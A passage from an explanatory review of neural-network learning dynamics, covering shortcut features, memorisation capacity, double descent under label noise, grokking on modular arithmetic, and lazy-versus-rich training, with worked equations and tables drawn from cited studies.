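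*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a case where frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that the later proof in *Gradient Starvation* concerns only the network's final response and does not track the gradient shrinking step by step.

A network can rely entirely on the simplest feature that predicts the label. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports tests in which several features each predicted the label perfectly. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all the others left it perfect. Each image in one dataset joined either a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 to a photograph of a truck. Larger networks and combinations of several networks still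 classified these images by the digit alone.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies that result. It returned to the digit-and-photograph task, treated the leading components of the networks' weights as their most important features, and found that the networks do attend to the photograph. Both findings can hold if a network learns some information about the vehicle but the digit determines its answer. Testing only the output would not detect that information, so it is safer to conclude from the 2020 result that the network did not use it than that the network did not learn it.

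A heuristic can also keep its influence when it has exceptions. In the squared-error analysis by Lim and colleagues, the final weight on a cluster's direction is π/(v + π), where π is the cluster's share of the data, v is the random variation within clusters, and each cluster's centre lies at distance 1 from the origin. With v = 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. With no variation, both get 1. So in this analysis, the common pattern keeps its advantage after training if the data are noisy.

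Exceptions can also help a network stop relying on the heuristic. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to classify the sum of five integers as odd or even. The heuristic was to check only whether the largest integer is odd or even. They varied the share of training examples on which this gives the right answer, then tested the networks on examples where it is always wrong. The table shows how many of 30 runs got every test example right at some point in training.

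| Share of training examples the heuristic gets right | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than guessing) | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

A better heuristic trapped more of the one-layer networks, as gradient starvation would suggest, but it made the two-layer networks more likely to learn the rule. Chou and Hoang propose that once the heuristic gets 90% of the examples right, almost all the remaining gradient comes from the 10% it gets wrong, and a network with enough capacity can use that gradient to build the rule. At the end of training, these exceptions did produce about 17 times as much gradient as the other examples in the two-layer networks. But they also produced about nine times as much in the trapped one-layer networks, so a strong signal from the exceptions is not enough for a network to learn the rule.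 The evidence is also correlational, since the experimenters did not alter the gradients directly to see whether the outcome changed.

More data contains more exceptions to the heuristic, so keeping it leads to more mistakes. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) scores each solution in bits, adding the length of its description to a penalty for its mistakes on each example. Suppose the heuristic takes 100 bits to describe and the rule takes 2,000, but the heuristic's penalty is half a bit more per example. The heuristic's total is then lower below 3,800 examples, and the rule's is lower above that. The paper reports that networks trained on coloured digits changed the features they relied on in the order this calculation predicts. The theory describes which solution an ideal learner would prefer for a given amount of data, but not how long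 gradient descent would take to reach it.

### Right on one test set and wrong on another

In the division task, the heuristic is right wherever it applies. Most heuristics are less reliable, and how well they appear to generalise depends on the test set. A network that classifies the bird photographs by background alone gets 95% right on new photographs from the same source. It gets 50% right if half of each kind of bird appears against each background, and none right if every bird appears against the wrong background. In the model of Davies and colleagues, the same trained network would therefore have a generalisation value g of 0.95, 0.5 or 0.

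The trapped networks of Chou and Hoang show the same split. When the heuristic was right on at least 70% of the training examples, one-layer networks averaged 90–100% accuracy on test examples where it works and 1–20% where it fails. Guessing would give 50%, so accuracy of 1–20% means these networks were following the heuristic and not merely failing to learn the task.

Researchers often call such a heuristic a shortcut, though *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition. One definition covers any feature that gives high accuracy on data from the same source as the training set, which would include the true rule. The paper instead compares two features on examples where they give conflicting answers, and defines the shortcut as the one that wrongly controls the output. Without such examples, no accuracy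 score can separate the two. If the largest integer had always matched the sum in both the training and the test data, a network that checked one number and a network that added all five would both have scored 100%.

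## How networks memorise, and why test error can rise and fall again

A network can reach high training accuracy either by storing its examples or by finding a regularity, so experimenters isolate memorisation by giving every input a random label. Any training accuracy well above chance must then come from memorisation, and accuracy on new inputs stays at chance.

Zhang and co-authors (2017) found that large networks can fit their training data perfectly even when the labels are random, according to *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025). Networks of the same kind often do well on new inputs when trained on the real labels, so being able to memorise their training data does not stop them from generalising.

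Arpit and co-authors (2017) found that training time, as well as size, strongly affects how much a network can store, as Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) note in *How much do language models memorize?* Arpit and co-authors were also among the first to report that networks learn correct labels before wrong ones. The linear argument about shared features suggests why. Thousands of correctly labelled frogs change the same weights in the same direction, while few other examples reinforce the changes made by a frog labelled "truck".

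### Measuring memory in bits

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation by compression. If a model gives a piece of data probability p, a standard coding method can store it in about −log₂ p bits. A token (a word or part of a word) that the model predicts with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and a token with probability 1/2,048 takes 11.

Their random data consisted of sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Without a trained model, one sequence takes 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of 1/2, the sequence takes only 64 bits, so the model must hold the other 640. Adding up these savings over the training set gives the total that the model has memorised. Its capacity is the largest total it reaches on any dataset:

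capacity = maximum over datasets of (bits needed without the model − bits needed with it)

Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random datasets of increasing size, for a million steps each. The models stored small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size, the amount they stored levelled off. This limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the precision added only 9%. The largest network they list has 6.86 million parameters and can store about 25 million bits at the lower precision, enough for roughly 36,000 of the random sequences. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the most compact way to store the data.

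These capacity estimates also depend on the network and the data. By the same definition, the transformers of Song and Ye, which had to store only one label per example, held less than a quarter as much per parameter. Morris and colleagues cite another estimate, of about 2 bits per parameter, for facts in language models.

Memorisation is harder to measure on real text because a model can predict some of the text without having stored it. A model that completes "2 to the power of 100 is" correctly may have seen the answer or may have calculated it. Morris and colleagues therefore count only the bits the model saves in encoding the text compared with a reference model, usually a larger one with much more training data. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits; if the trained model needs 220, it has memorised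 none. By this measure, a model can memorise part of a passage without being able to repeat it word for word.

In experiments by Morris and colleagues, models trained on text memorised it until their capacity was full. With still more text, they memorised less and predicted new text better. The researchers call this double descent and the start of the improvement grokking, but their curves show changes with the amount of data, not with training time. One theory they mention is that a model without room to store examples separately has to share information between them, which leads it to generalise.

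The network that Power and colleagues trained on half of the division table had ample capacity to memorise that half, so a lack of capacity cannot explain grokking there. Something else must have favoured the general rule.

### The cost of one more example

Memorising n random labels, each with V equally likely values, takes n × log₂ V bits. For division modulo 97, memorising the whole table takes about 61,000 bits, twice as many as the training half. The rule takes the same number of bits in both cases, because the dividend and the divisor determine the answer to every new pair. Each added example therefore makes the memorising solution 6.6 bits larger relative to the rule, and also slower to learn.

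This count of bits explains why more data should favour the rule, but it cannot predict when a network will switch from one solution to the other, because gradient descent does not minimise the count directly.

Wrong labels complicate the comparison. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so storing every label takes about 166,000 bits. If 20% of the labels are wrong at random, a network that recognises every object perfectly still has to store which images are exceptions (about 36,000 bits) and which of the nine wrong labels each exception has (about 32,000 bits). Each additional image then takes 1.4 bits on average, compared with 3.3 for plain memorisation. The general solution still needs less storage, but the amount now also grows with the data, and no network can reach 100% training accuracy without memorising the exceptions.

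### Test error with wrong labels

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues trained 18-layer networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, with 20% of the labels wrong, for up to 4,000 epochs (passes through the training set). In the smallest networks, which could not fit all the labels, test error kept falling. In medium-sized networks, which could only just fit them, it fell and then rose. In large networks it fell, rose to a peak around the time training error approached zero, and fell again. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports the same fall, rise and second fall in another family of convolutional networks, again only above a certain width.

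In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) gave 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label and trained a seven-layer network without convolutions. They tracked the correct and wrong labels separately.

For the first 100 epochs, the network learned only the correctly labelled images, and the test loss fell. The correct labels are the majority and are consistent with one another, so what the network learns from them also helps it classify new images.

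Between epochs 100 and 7,000 it fitted the wrong labels as well, and the test loss rose.

From epoch 7,000 to the end of training at epoch 100,000, the test loss fell again, while the network's fit to the wrong labels improved slightly.

An invented example shows how memorised errors can do harm at one stage and little harm later. Suppose a new image and the training images most similar to it always show the same kind of object, but 20% of the training labels are wrong. A program that copies the label of the most similar image is right 80% of the time, while one that takes the most common label among the five most similar images is right at least 94% of the time. If both programs also use a lookup table for the training images themselves, both fit every wrong label perfectly, but the second still does much better on new images. The harm depends on how much a stored label influences the answers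 to other inputs. Researchers call it benign overfitting when a model fits wrong labels and still does well on new inputs.

Kubo and colleagues looked for signs of such a separation inside the network by comparing its average internal activity on correctly and wrongly labelled images of the same class. The difference grew during training, especially in the layers near the output. Test images that the network classified correctly produced activity like that of the correctly labelled training images, while those it misclassified produced activity more like that of the mislabelled ones.

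They also noticed that one unit in the second layer became far more active than its neighbours at about the time the recovery began. Its activity depended on what the image showed, not on the label. They propose that a small part of the network comes to handle the general pattern, which leaves the rest free to store the exceptions.

The evidence does not fully support this proposal. A five-layer network separated correctly and wrongly labelled images about as well and fitted the wrong labels equally well, and it also developed highly active units, yet it showed no double descent in ten times as many epochs. Earlier work on a much smaller network had found the two kinds of image close together in its internal representations. Kubo and colleagues attribute that result to the network's size.

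### Explanations based on learning speed

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the curve using effective model complexity, the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. This number grows as training continues. They suggest that test error can behave oddly when this number is close to the size of the training set. In their view, there is then effectively only one way to fit the data, and forcing the model to fit wrong labels disrupts its answers everywhere else. With more capacity, there are many ways to fit the data, and gradient descent can find one that fits the wrong labels without disrupting the other answers much.

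Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, argue that the curve over training time has a different cause. They begin with a linear model that learns from noisy answers and has many more examples than features. Apart from a constant, its test error is close to a sum with one term per feature:

error from one feature = S q² + N (1 − q)²

Here q is the share of the feature's weight that the model has not yet learned. It starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is again the feature's average squared size. S is the strength of the true signal in the feature, so the first part is the error from not having learned that signal. N is the variance of the noise divided by the number of examples, and the second part is the error from fitting that noise. The first part falls while the second rises, so the total error follows a U-shaped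 curve with its lowest point at q = N/(S + N).

If the features have different values of λ, their curves reach their lowest points at different times. Heckel and Yilmaz illustrate this with two features of equal signal strength, S = 2.25, one of which the model learns about 46 times as fast as the other. The table uses their features with an invented noise level, N = 2.25, high enough to make the shape obvious.

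| Step | Error from fast feature | Error from slow feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 14 | 1.13 | 2.18 | 3.31 |
| 70 | 2.13 | 1.93 | 4.06 |
| 616 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 3.38 |

The total error falls, rises and falls again. The second fall comes entirely from the slow feature, and the model keeps the noise it has fitted with the fast feature. With this much noise, the slow feature's error would eventually rise too and bring the total back to 4.50. A larger step size for the slow feature makes both features' errors reach their lowest point at step 14, which removes the hump and reduces the lowest total from 3.31 to 2.25.

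In work cited by Davies and colleagues, Heckel and Yilmaz applied this remedy to neural networks layer by layer. It removed the double descent and lowered the best test error reached during training. The slow layers were the early ones in an 18-layer network and the final one in a five-layer convolutional network, so a mismatch in either direction can produce double descent. In the abstract of the conference version of *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, they more cautiously describe the remedy as "mitigating" the effect.

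They also found that training longer and using a larger network affect variance differently. Variance is the part of the test error that comes from a network's dependence on its particular training examples. Earlier studies had found that variance rises and then falls as models get larger, but in the five-layer network it only rose as training continued. This is further evidence against the second claim of Davies and colleagues, that size and training time have similar effects.

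Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, tested the role of slow features in two ways, using the 18-layer network and CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels. First, they simplified the training images by breaking them down into components and keeping only those that explain the most variation between images. These mostly describe large shapes and areas of colour. With the top 100 components, which account for 90% of the variation, the network could still fit its training set, but the double descent disappeared. Test error was higher, as expected if the missing details were useful. This supports the idea that slow features cause the second fall, although fine details also help a network tell individual images apart, so removing them may have affected memorisation too.

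Their second test did not change the images. At various points in training, they replaced the last layer's weights with approximately the values they would reach if that layer finished training on the features available at that point. This removed the double descent at every noise level they tried, from 0 to 40%, and test error was as low as in normal training or lower. So the earlier layers had already learned useful features by the time of the hump in test error, but the last layer was not yet using them well.

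In Chou and colleagues' experiment with wrong labels, however, the encoder itself got worse as test accuracy fell. A fully trained last layer should not hide that damage. The damage may lie in different parts of different networks, or the two ways of measuring it may not be comparable.

Pezeshki and co-authors (2021) derived epoch-wise double descent in a linear teacher-student model, in which one linear model generates the answers and a second learns from them. According to Kubo and colleagues, the cause was again a difference in timing, as the second model learns features faster when they vary more between examples.

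These derivations use only fast and slow features, rather than the three solutions of Davies and colleagues, and the noise enters through the same features that carry the signal. In Stephenson and Lee's linear model, the noise affects only the fast features. Double descent can therefore occur without a separate memorising solution, so the curve alone is not evidence that a network has one. Tracking the wrong labels separately, as Kubo and colleagues did, gives better evidence.

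### How much noise it takes

Stephenson and Lee also varied the share of wrong labels, averaging over ten runs at each setting. With no wrong labels, test error fell steadily at every width. With 2.5% wrong labels, the standard-width network showed a small hump in test error, barely larger than the random fluctuations. From 2.5% to 5%, the second fall reached a lower error than the first, so stopping at the first low point would have left the error higher than it needed to be. At 10%, the error was lower at the first low point, and further training did not improve on it.

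Nakkiran and colleagues also found no double descent over training time in any setting they checked without added wrong labels, although several of those settings showed it over network size. This is hard to explain using effective model complexity, which passes the size of the training set whether or not the labels are correct. Stephenson and Lee consider their last-layer experiment a counterexample to that explanation. The original hypothesis is only that test error *might* rise in the critical range, so a curve without a hump does not strictly refute it, but allowing both outcomes also means that it predicts little.

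Jeffares and van der Schaar note that double descent over network size is generally absent from studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) suggests that one case of it on handwritten digits may be an artefact of a change in how the experimenters set the initial weights.

### Is the recovery a slow rule?

Davies and colleagues treat the late improvements in double descent and grokking as the same kind of event. de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, also argue for a common mechanism. They propose that a network fits its training data quickly, then goes through a slow compression phase in which its hidden layers discard details of the input but keep the information that predicts the answer.

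The experiment used two tasks, modular division and composing permutations of five objects. In the division run, training error was close to zero by about step 5,000, and the network generalised at about step 100,000. The hidden layer began to lose information about the input around the time test error began its second fall. The same thing happened with permutations, at a later step. The experiment found a double descent curve inside grokking, and compression coincided with recovery in both tasks. But these are standard grokking tasks with no wrong labels, so the experiment did not test whether compression also explains the recovery on badly labelled images.

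The two recoveries probably differ. The rule for division gives the right answer to every training pair, so the network no longer needs its stored answers once it has learned the rule. But no general rule for recognising objects can produce labels that someone changed at random, so a network that fits all of them must memorise them, as the network did in the experiment of Kubo and colleagues. The recovery there made memorisation less harmful but did not replace it.

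Wrong labels also expose a problem in the equations of Davies and colleagues. Suppose that a slow pattern recognises every object correctly, but 20% of the training labels are wrong. The pattern disagrees with the wrong labels, so its coverage is 0.8. If the heuristic covers only examples that the slow pattern also covers, the equations give a final test accuracy of 0.80. But such a network would score 100% on correctly labelled test images. The equations assume that a pattern can handle the same share of new inputs as it covers of the training examples, so they give the right figure only if the test set has the same proportion of wrong labels as the training set.

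Nakkiran and colleagues think wrong labels matter because they make the data hard for the network to model, not because they are random. If someone changed the labels with a complicated secret formula, a perfect rule would exist, but they would still expect the same double descent because the network could not find the formula. By this argument, whether the network needs to memorise depends on what it can learn as well as on the data.

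That weakens the contrast in principle, but the two slow solutions that researchers have found are still quite different. In modular arithmetic, the network learns a procedure that is right on every input. In the image experiments, slow features such as fine visual detail improve accuracy on many images but fail on others. They are more like a better heuristic learned late than a slow general rule. Unequal learning speeds explain the shape of both curves well, but the experiments on wrong labels give little reason to think that a network has found the true relation between input and output when its test error falls a second time.

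## Why general rules are learned slowly

Researchers can show that a network has learned the true rule for modular addition by examining its internal computations and finding the procedure it uses. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a small transformer trained on addition modulo 113. The procedure has several parts that are useful only in combination, which helps explain why networks take so long to learn it.

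### Addition on a circle

The numbers 0 to 112 can be spaced evenly around a circle, so that each corresponds to an angle. Adding two numbers modulo 113 then means adding their angles, because a full turn leads back to the same point. The network uses several such circles. On each of them, counting up by 1 moves k/113 of a turn, where k is a whole number called the frequency. On the circle with k = 14, the number 50 lies at 22/113 of a turn and 100 lies at 44/113. These angles add up to 66/113 of a turn, the position of 37, which is 50 + 100 modulo 113.

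A, B and C are the angles of the inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, all at one frequency.

1. The embedding turns a into cos A and sin A, and b into cos B and sin B.
2. The attention layer and the hidden layer multiply and combine these numbers to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle. For the cosine, cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.
3. For every candidate c, the output layer calculates cos(A + B − C), which is cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C. The result is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
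4. The network adds these scores over all its frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny, since the right answer would score 1 and the closest wrong answer 0.9985. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, because a wrong answer that is close to the right one on some circles is far from it on others.

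Several checks support this description. Of the 512 units in the hidden layer, 433 responded mostly to a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the test loss fell to about a fifth of its original value. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing everything else made it slightly better. The last result is hard to explain unless the network's correct answers come almost entirely from the five waves.

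This is one of several slow rules that a network can learn for the same task. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes earlier work by Zhong and co-authors, who found that transformers also arrange the numbers in a circle but then use one of two methods, nicknamed "Clock" (the method above) and "Pizza". The Clock method could also handle most of the division table, where subtracting exponents means turning backwards on a circle with 96 positions.

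### The circuit grows before test accuracy moves

Nanda and colleagues had trained the network with strong weight decay on 30% of the pairs. Once they knew which frequencies the finished network used, they tracked those frequencies through training with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the rule improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those five frequencies are removed. Stored answers depend on many frequencies, so removing five barely affects them. A high excluded loss therefore means that the network now relies on the rule even for examples it had memorised.

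| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

Circuit formation took nearly six times as long as memorisation and was not visible in the training or test loss. Test accuracy jumped only during cleanup, when the total size of the weights dropped sharply and the embedding and output weights became concentrated on a few frequencies.

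A partly built rule can be present without improving the test score because the memorised answers interfere with it. On a test pair, the memorising circuit adds scores for wrong answers, and these can outweigh the rule's small margin. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the jump in test score as the point after which the rule can compete with the noise from the memorised solution. Swaroop's experiment is consistent with this, since cleaning up the waves in an early snapshot revealed a mostly working rule. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* uses an argument about parameter size to address the separate question of why the network then discards the memorised answers.

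Both measures require the final frequencies, so researchers can use them to reconstruct a training run but not to forecast one. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

They also found that with enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappears. Both losses then fall sharply together, but only after a number of epochs. So the rule takes time to learn even when the network doesn't memorise the training set first. Interference from memorised answers can lengthen the delay, but something about the rule itself must also make it slow to learn.

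### A product of small factors

In the circle method, a frequency contributes to the right answer only if the embedding contains a wave of that frequency for both inputs, the hidden layer combines the two waves, and the output layer reads off the result. The strength of the contribution is therefore roughly a product of several weights. These weights start small, so their product grows very slowly at first.

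To see how slowly, suppose that a solution's strength is the product of n weights, all of which start at a small value ε. Let g be the rate at which the loss would fall if the product grew, and hold g constant. Gradient descent changes each weight at a speed of g times the product of the other weights. If the weights stay equal, each one (call it u) obeys

du/dt = g × uⁿ⁻¹

The table gives the time the product takes to reach 1.

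| Number of factors | Growth of each weight | Time to reach 1 | If ε = 0.01 | If ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g | (1 − ε)/g | 0.99/g | 1.0/g |
| 2 | gu | ln(1/ε)/g | 4.6/g | 6.9/g |
| 3 | gu² | (1/ε − 1)/g | 99/g | 999/g |
| 4 | gu³ | (1/ε² − 1)/(2g) | about 5,000/g | about 500,000/g |

The starting size of the weights, ε, hardly matters when there is one factor, but with three factors the learning time is about 1/(gε). Starting with weights a tenth as large therefore makes learning take ten times as long.

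The growth is also very uneven. With three factors and ε = 0.01, the product is only 0.001 at time 90/g, after nine-tenths of the wait. It then rises from 0.1 to 1 in the last 1.2/g. The same equation holds throughout, including during this rapid rise.

More factors also exaggerate small differences between solutions. Suppose one solution has gradient g and another has 0.9g, with ε = 0.01. When the stronger one is complete, the weaker one has reached 40% of full strength if each has two factors, but less than 0.1% if each has three. This agrees with *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019), which proves for simplified models that two-factor models learn features one at a time only if the initial weights are exponentially small, while deeper models do so even with much larger initial weights.

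*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) calls the mechanism dynamical feedback, because the size of each layer's weights sets how fast the other layers learn. In the paper's two-factor model, g shrinks as the product of the factors approaches its target, which gives the S-curve of the two-layer linear networks above.

The times in the table are illustrative. Real weights start at different sizes, some not small, and the effect of extra factors on training time depends on what the comparison holds fixed. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) reports that deeper models with small initial weights took much longer to converge. In another comparison in the same paper, which rescaled time by depth, the deeper models converged faster.

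The gradient doesn't stay constant either, partly because of memorisation. If stored answers reduce the error on the training examples to a fiftieth, as in the example from Nguyen and Reddy, g also shrinks to a fiftieth. In terms of the original g, the three-factor time rises from 99/g to almost 5,000/g. The network can store those answers quickly because it can do so by adjusting only the final layer, which is a one-factor problem, while the rest of the network keeps its random starting weights.

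In this model, weight decay would delay the rule because it shrinks the rule's small factors along with everything else, and strong enough weight decay would prevent the rule from ever getting started. But Nanda and colleagues found that less weight decay made grokking take much longer, and that their networks did not grok at all without any regularisation. This is probably because weight decay also weakens the memorised answers, which raises the training error and restores some of the gradient needed to learn the rule.

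### Large initial weights

Larger weights also slowed the rule down in several experiments, which is surprising if small weights slow it. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on ordinary data by enlarging the initial weights by a constant factor.

They explain the delay by the weight norm, the overall size of all the weights taken together. They propose that solutions that generalise lie near a certain norm, w_c. Networks with a larger norm can fit the training set in many ways, most of which do badly on new inputs. A network that starts at a norm w₀ well above w_c soon finds one of these bad solutions nearby. The training error is then almost zero, so only weight decay still moves the weights. It shrinks the norm as w₀ × exp(−γt), where γ is the strength of the decay, and the norm reaches w_c at

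t = ln(w₀/w_c)/γ

A network that starts at twice the right norm would take a time of 0.69/γ to shrink to it, so raising γ from 0.03 to 1 should cut the delay to about a thirtieth.

Liu and colleagues tested this on small networks trained to imitate another small network from 100 examples. When the initial weights were twice the standard size, the time to fit the training set didn't depend on the weight decay strength γ, while the time to do well on the test set was inversely proportional to γ, as predicted. Without weight decay, these networks never generalised. When the initial weights were half the standard size, the networks generalised quickly at every setting of γ.

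Large initial weights and little data also delayed generalisation on other tasks. On 1,000 images of handwritten digits, test accuracy improved long after the network had fitted the training set. On film reviews, a network with initial weights six times the usual size fitted 1,000 training examples within 100 steps but began to generalise only around step 1,000, though less abruptly. A network that predicted a property of molecules had initial weights three times the usual size, and its test loss dropped sharply near step 10,000.

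That last network had no weight decay, so by the formula above it should never have learned the general rule. Liu and colleagues infer that it did so because of some implicit regularisation, a preference built into the training method. This is possible, but then the formula covers only some of the cases in their paper.

Arithmetic needs a further explanation, since networks grok on it with standard initial weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the embedding. For addition modulo p, the later layers have to tell apart about p² cases if the embedding arranges the numbers randomly, but only about p if it arranges them usefully. When p = 113, that is nearly 13,000 cases compared with roughly a hundred. An initial weight norm that suits the random arrangement is therefore too large for the useful one. The norm also rises well above its initial value while the network overfits, then falls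 when the network generalises. When Liu and colleagues held the norm at a small value throughout training, they almost eliminated grokking.

### From fixed features to changing ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that the weight norm matters only indirectly. In lazy training, a network fits its data while its weights change so little, in relative terms, that its internal features stay as they were at the start. It then behaves like the linear model described by the neural tangent kernel. In rich training, the features change to suit the task. Kumar and colleagues propose that the memorising solution in grokking is the lazy solution, and that the network generalises later, when its features change.

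A product of two weights shows why large initial values make training lazy. Suppose that one weight starts at 10 and the other at 0, and the product has to reach 1. The second weight grows at a speed of 10g, so the product reaches 1 in a time of only 0.01/g. In that time the first weight grows from 10 to 10.0005, so the model fits its target almost entirely by changing one layer. The two-factor delay in the earlier table occurs only when both weights start small.

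Multiplying the network's output by a large constant α has a similar effect, because a tiny change in the weights then produces a large change in the output. Kumar and colleagues used this to separate the effect of lazy training from that of the weight norm. They kept the size of the initial weights fixed and reduced α, which eliminated grokking in both Liu and colleagues' handwritten-digit experiment and Nanda and colleagues' transformer. Increasing α lengthened the delay before the network generalised.

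Grokking doesn't require the weight norm to shrink. A network with 100 hidden units learned addition modulo 23 from 90% of the pairs, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. Its test loss fell long after its training loss, and its weight norm increased throughout training.

The theory also explains why grokking needs the right amount of data. Kumar and colleagues analysed a task in which the answer is the square of one hidden combination of D inputs. A model with fixed features needs on the order of D² examples to learn the task, while a network that adapts its features needs on the order of D. With 100 inputs, that is about 10,000 examples compared with 100. Between those amounts, a network can fit the training set with its initial features but can't generalise until the features change. With far more data, the initial features would be good enough to generalise, and with far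 less, the network wouldn't generalise however long it trained.

Another experiment used the same inputs with labels that were more or less difficult for the network's initial features. With the easiest labels, training and test error fell together. With moderately difficult labels, the network grokked, and with the hardest, it never generalised from the data it had.

These results conflict with those of Nanda and colleagues, whose networks needed regularisation to grok. Both findings can hold, because the two groups used different networks, loss functions and shares of the table. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) offers a way to combine them. In its analysis, training moves quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the rich one through solutions that fit the training set. Weight decay triggers or speeds up this drift. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning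 Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the norm's correlation with grokging is widely observed but the causal relationship is unclear, and that generalisation sometimes coincides with instability and a rapid increase in the norm.

Kumar and colleagues do not predict how long the transition takes, and they say that the role of adaptive optimisers, which most grokking experiments use, is still poorly understood. Their experiments with α show that laziness controls the delay, but not that a typical grokking network keeps its features fixed until shortly before the jump.

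### Slow features, fast final layer

Chou and colleagues tested that last point on three tasks. For each one they trained both a transformer and a simpler network without attention.

| Task | Possible inputs | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | 6,328 pairs (order ignored) | 3,164 or 3,797 |
| Composing two permutations of five items | 14,400 pairs | 5,760 or 6,000 |
| Parity of 3 hidden positions among 40 | About 1.1 trillion strings | 1,000 or 1,200 |

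In the parity task, inputs are strings of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the values at three fixed positions that the network has to discover. The task is an extreme case of a rule whose parts are useful only together. A network that has found only two of the three positions can do no better than guess, because the third value flips the answer half the time.

The critical dimension measures the encoder's quality. It is roughly the number of randomly chosen directions needed to keep the classes separable at least half the time, so lower is better. It fell gradually throughout training, whereas it should have stayed flat and then dropped if the features had stayed fixed until the jump in test accuracy.

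On test inputs, 5–50% of the improvement came before the jump. This is more informative than the larger share on training inputs, because a network can make its training classes easier to separate by pulling together examples with the same label, which is compatible with memorising them. A share of 50% means the encoder has clearly made progress on new inputs before the accuracy shows it, while 5% is close to what the lazy-to-rich account predicts. Chou and colleagues placed the start of the jump early, in most tasks at the point where test accuracy passed 5% of its eventual maximum, so the earlier period can include little of the visible improvement.

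They then examined the final layer by measuring how closely similarities between representations match the labels. This match indicates how fast a new final layer would begin to learn if the encoder stopped changing. Before the jump, the match was much better for training inputs than for test inputs. In the simpler network on permutations, the gap was largest around the time training accuracy reached 100%, then shrank towards zero as the network generalised. The gap was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking. The final layer was therefore learning mainly from structure that only the training examples had.

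The comparison runs usually differed from the grokking runs in more than one respect, such as the amount of data. The transformer on addition gives the cleanest test, because both versions trained on the same number of pairs and differed only in the initial scale of the final layer and the learning rate adjusted to match. This scale works much like the α of Kumar and colleagues, so the two groups agree on what lengthens the delay, but they disagree about what happens to the features during it. Chou and colleagues write in one appendix that a large scale pushes the network towards rich training, and in another that it induces lazy training. The second statement matches Kumar and colleagues.

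Another limit is that each setting had only three runs, and the parity transformer grokked in only one of its three. Still, gradual improvement is consistent with the circuit measurements of Nanda and colleagues. It also fits the product model, in which the factors start growing well before their product is large enough to notice. "Lazy" and "rich" are probably better understood as the ends of a scale than as two stages with a sudden switch between them.

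### Two suspected artefacts

Chou and colleagues also claim that some published examples of delayed generalisation come from unusual training conditions that damage the network, not from a general rule that is slow to learn. One example is Liu and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits. Chou and colleagues confirmed the decline of its encoder, mentioned earlier, by freezing the encoder and training a new final layer on it, with strong weight decay to discourage memorising. The new layer's accuracy fell over the same period in which the critical dimension rose. The network eventually reached about 80% test accuracy, whereas a support vector machine, a standard older method, gets close to 98% on these digits.

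That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems if, as is usual, the 98% comes from training on the full 60,000 images rather than 1,000. The control also changes the amount of data. Chou and colleagues restored the standard initial weights and raised the number of images from 1,000 to 10,000 at the same time, so we can't tell which change made grokking disappear. Kumar and colleagues had already removed the delay on this task by reducing α alone, which suggests that laziness contributes to it. The encoder's decline is still good evidence that late improvement on the digits differs from late improvement on addition, where the encoder improved throughout.

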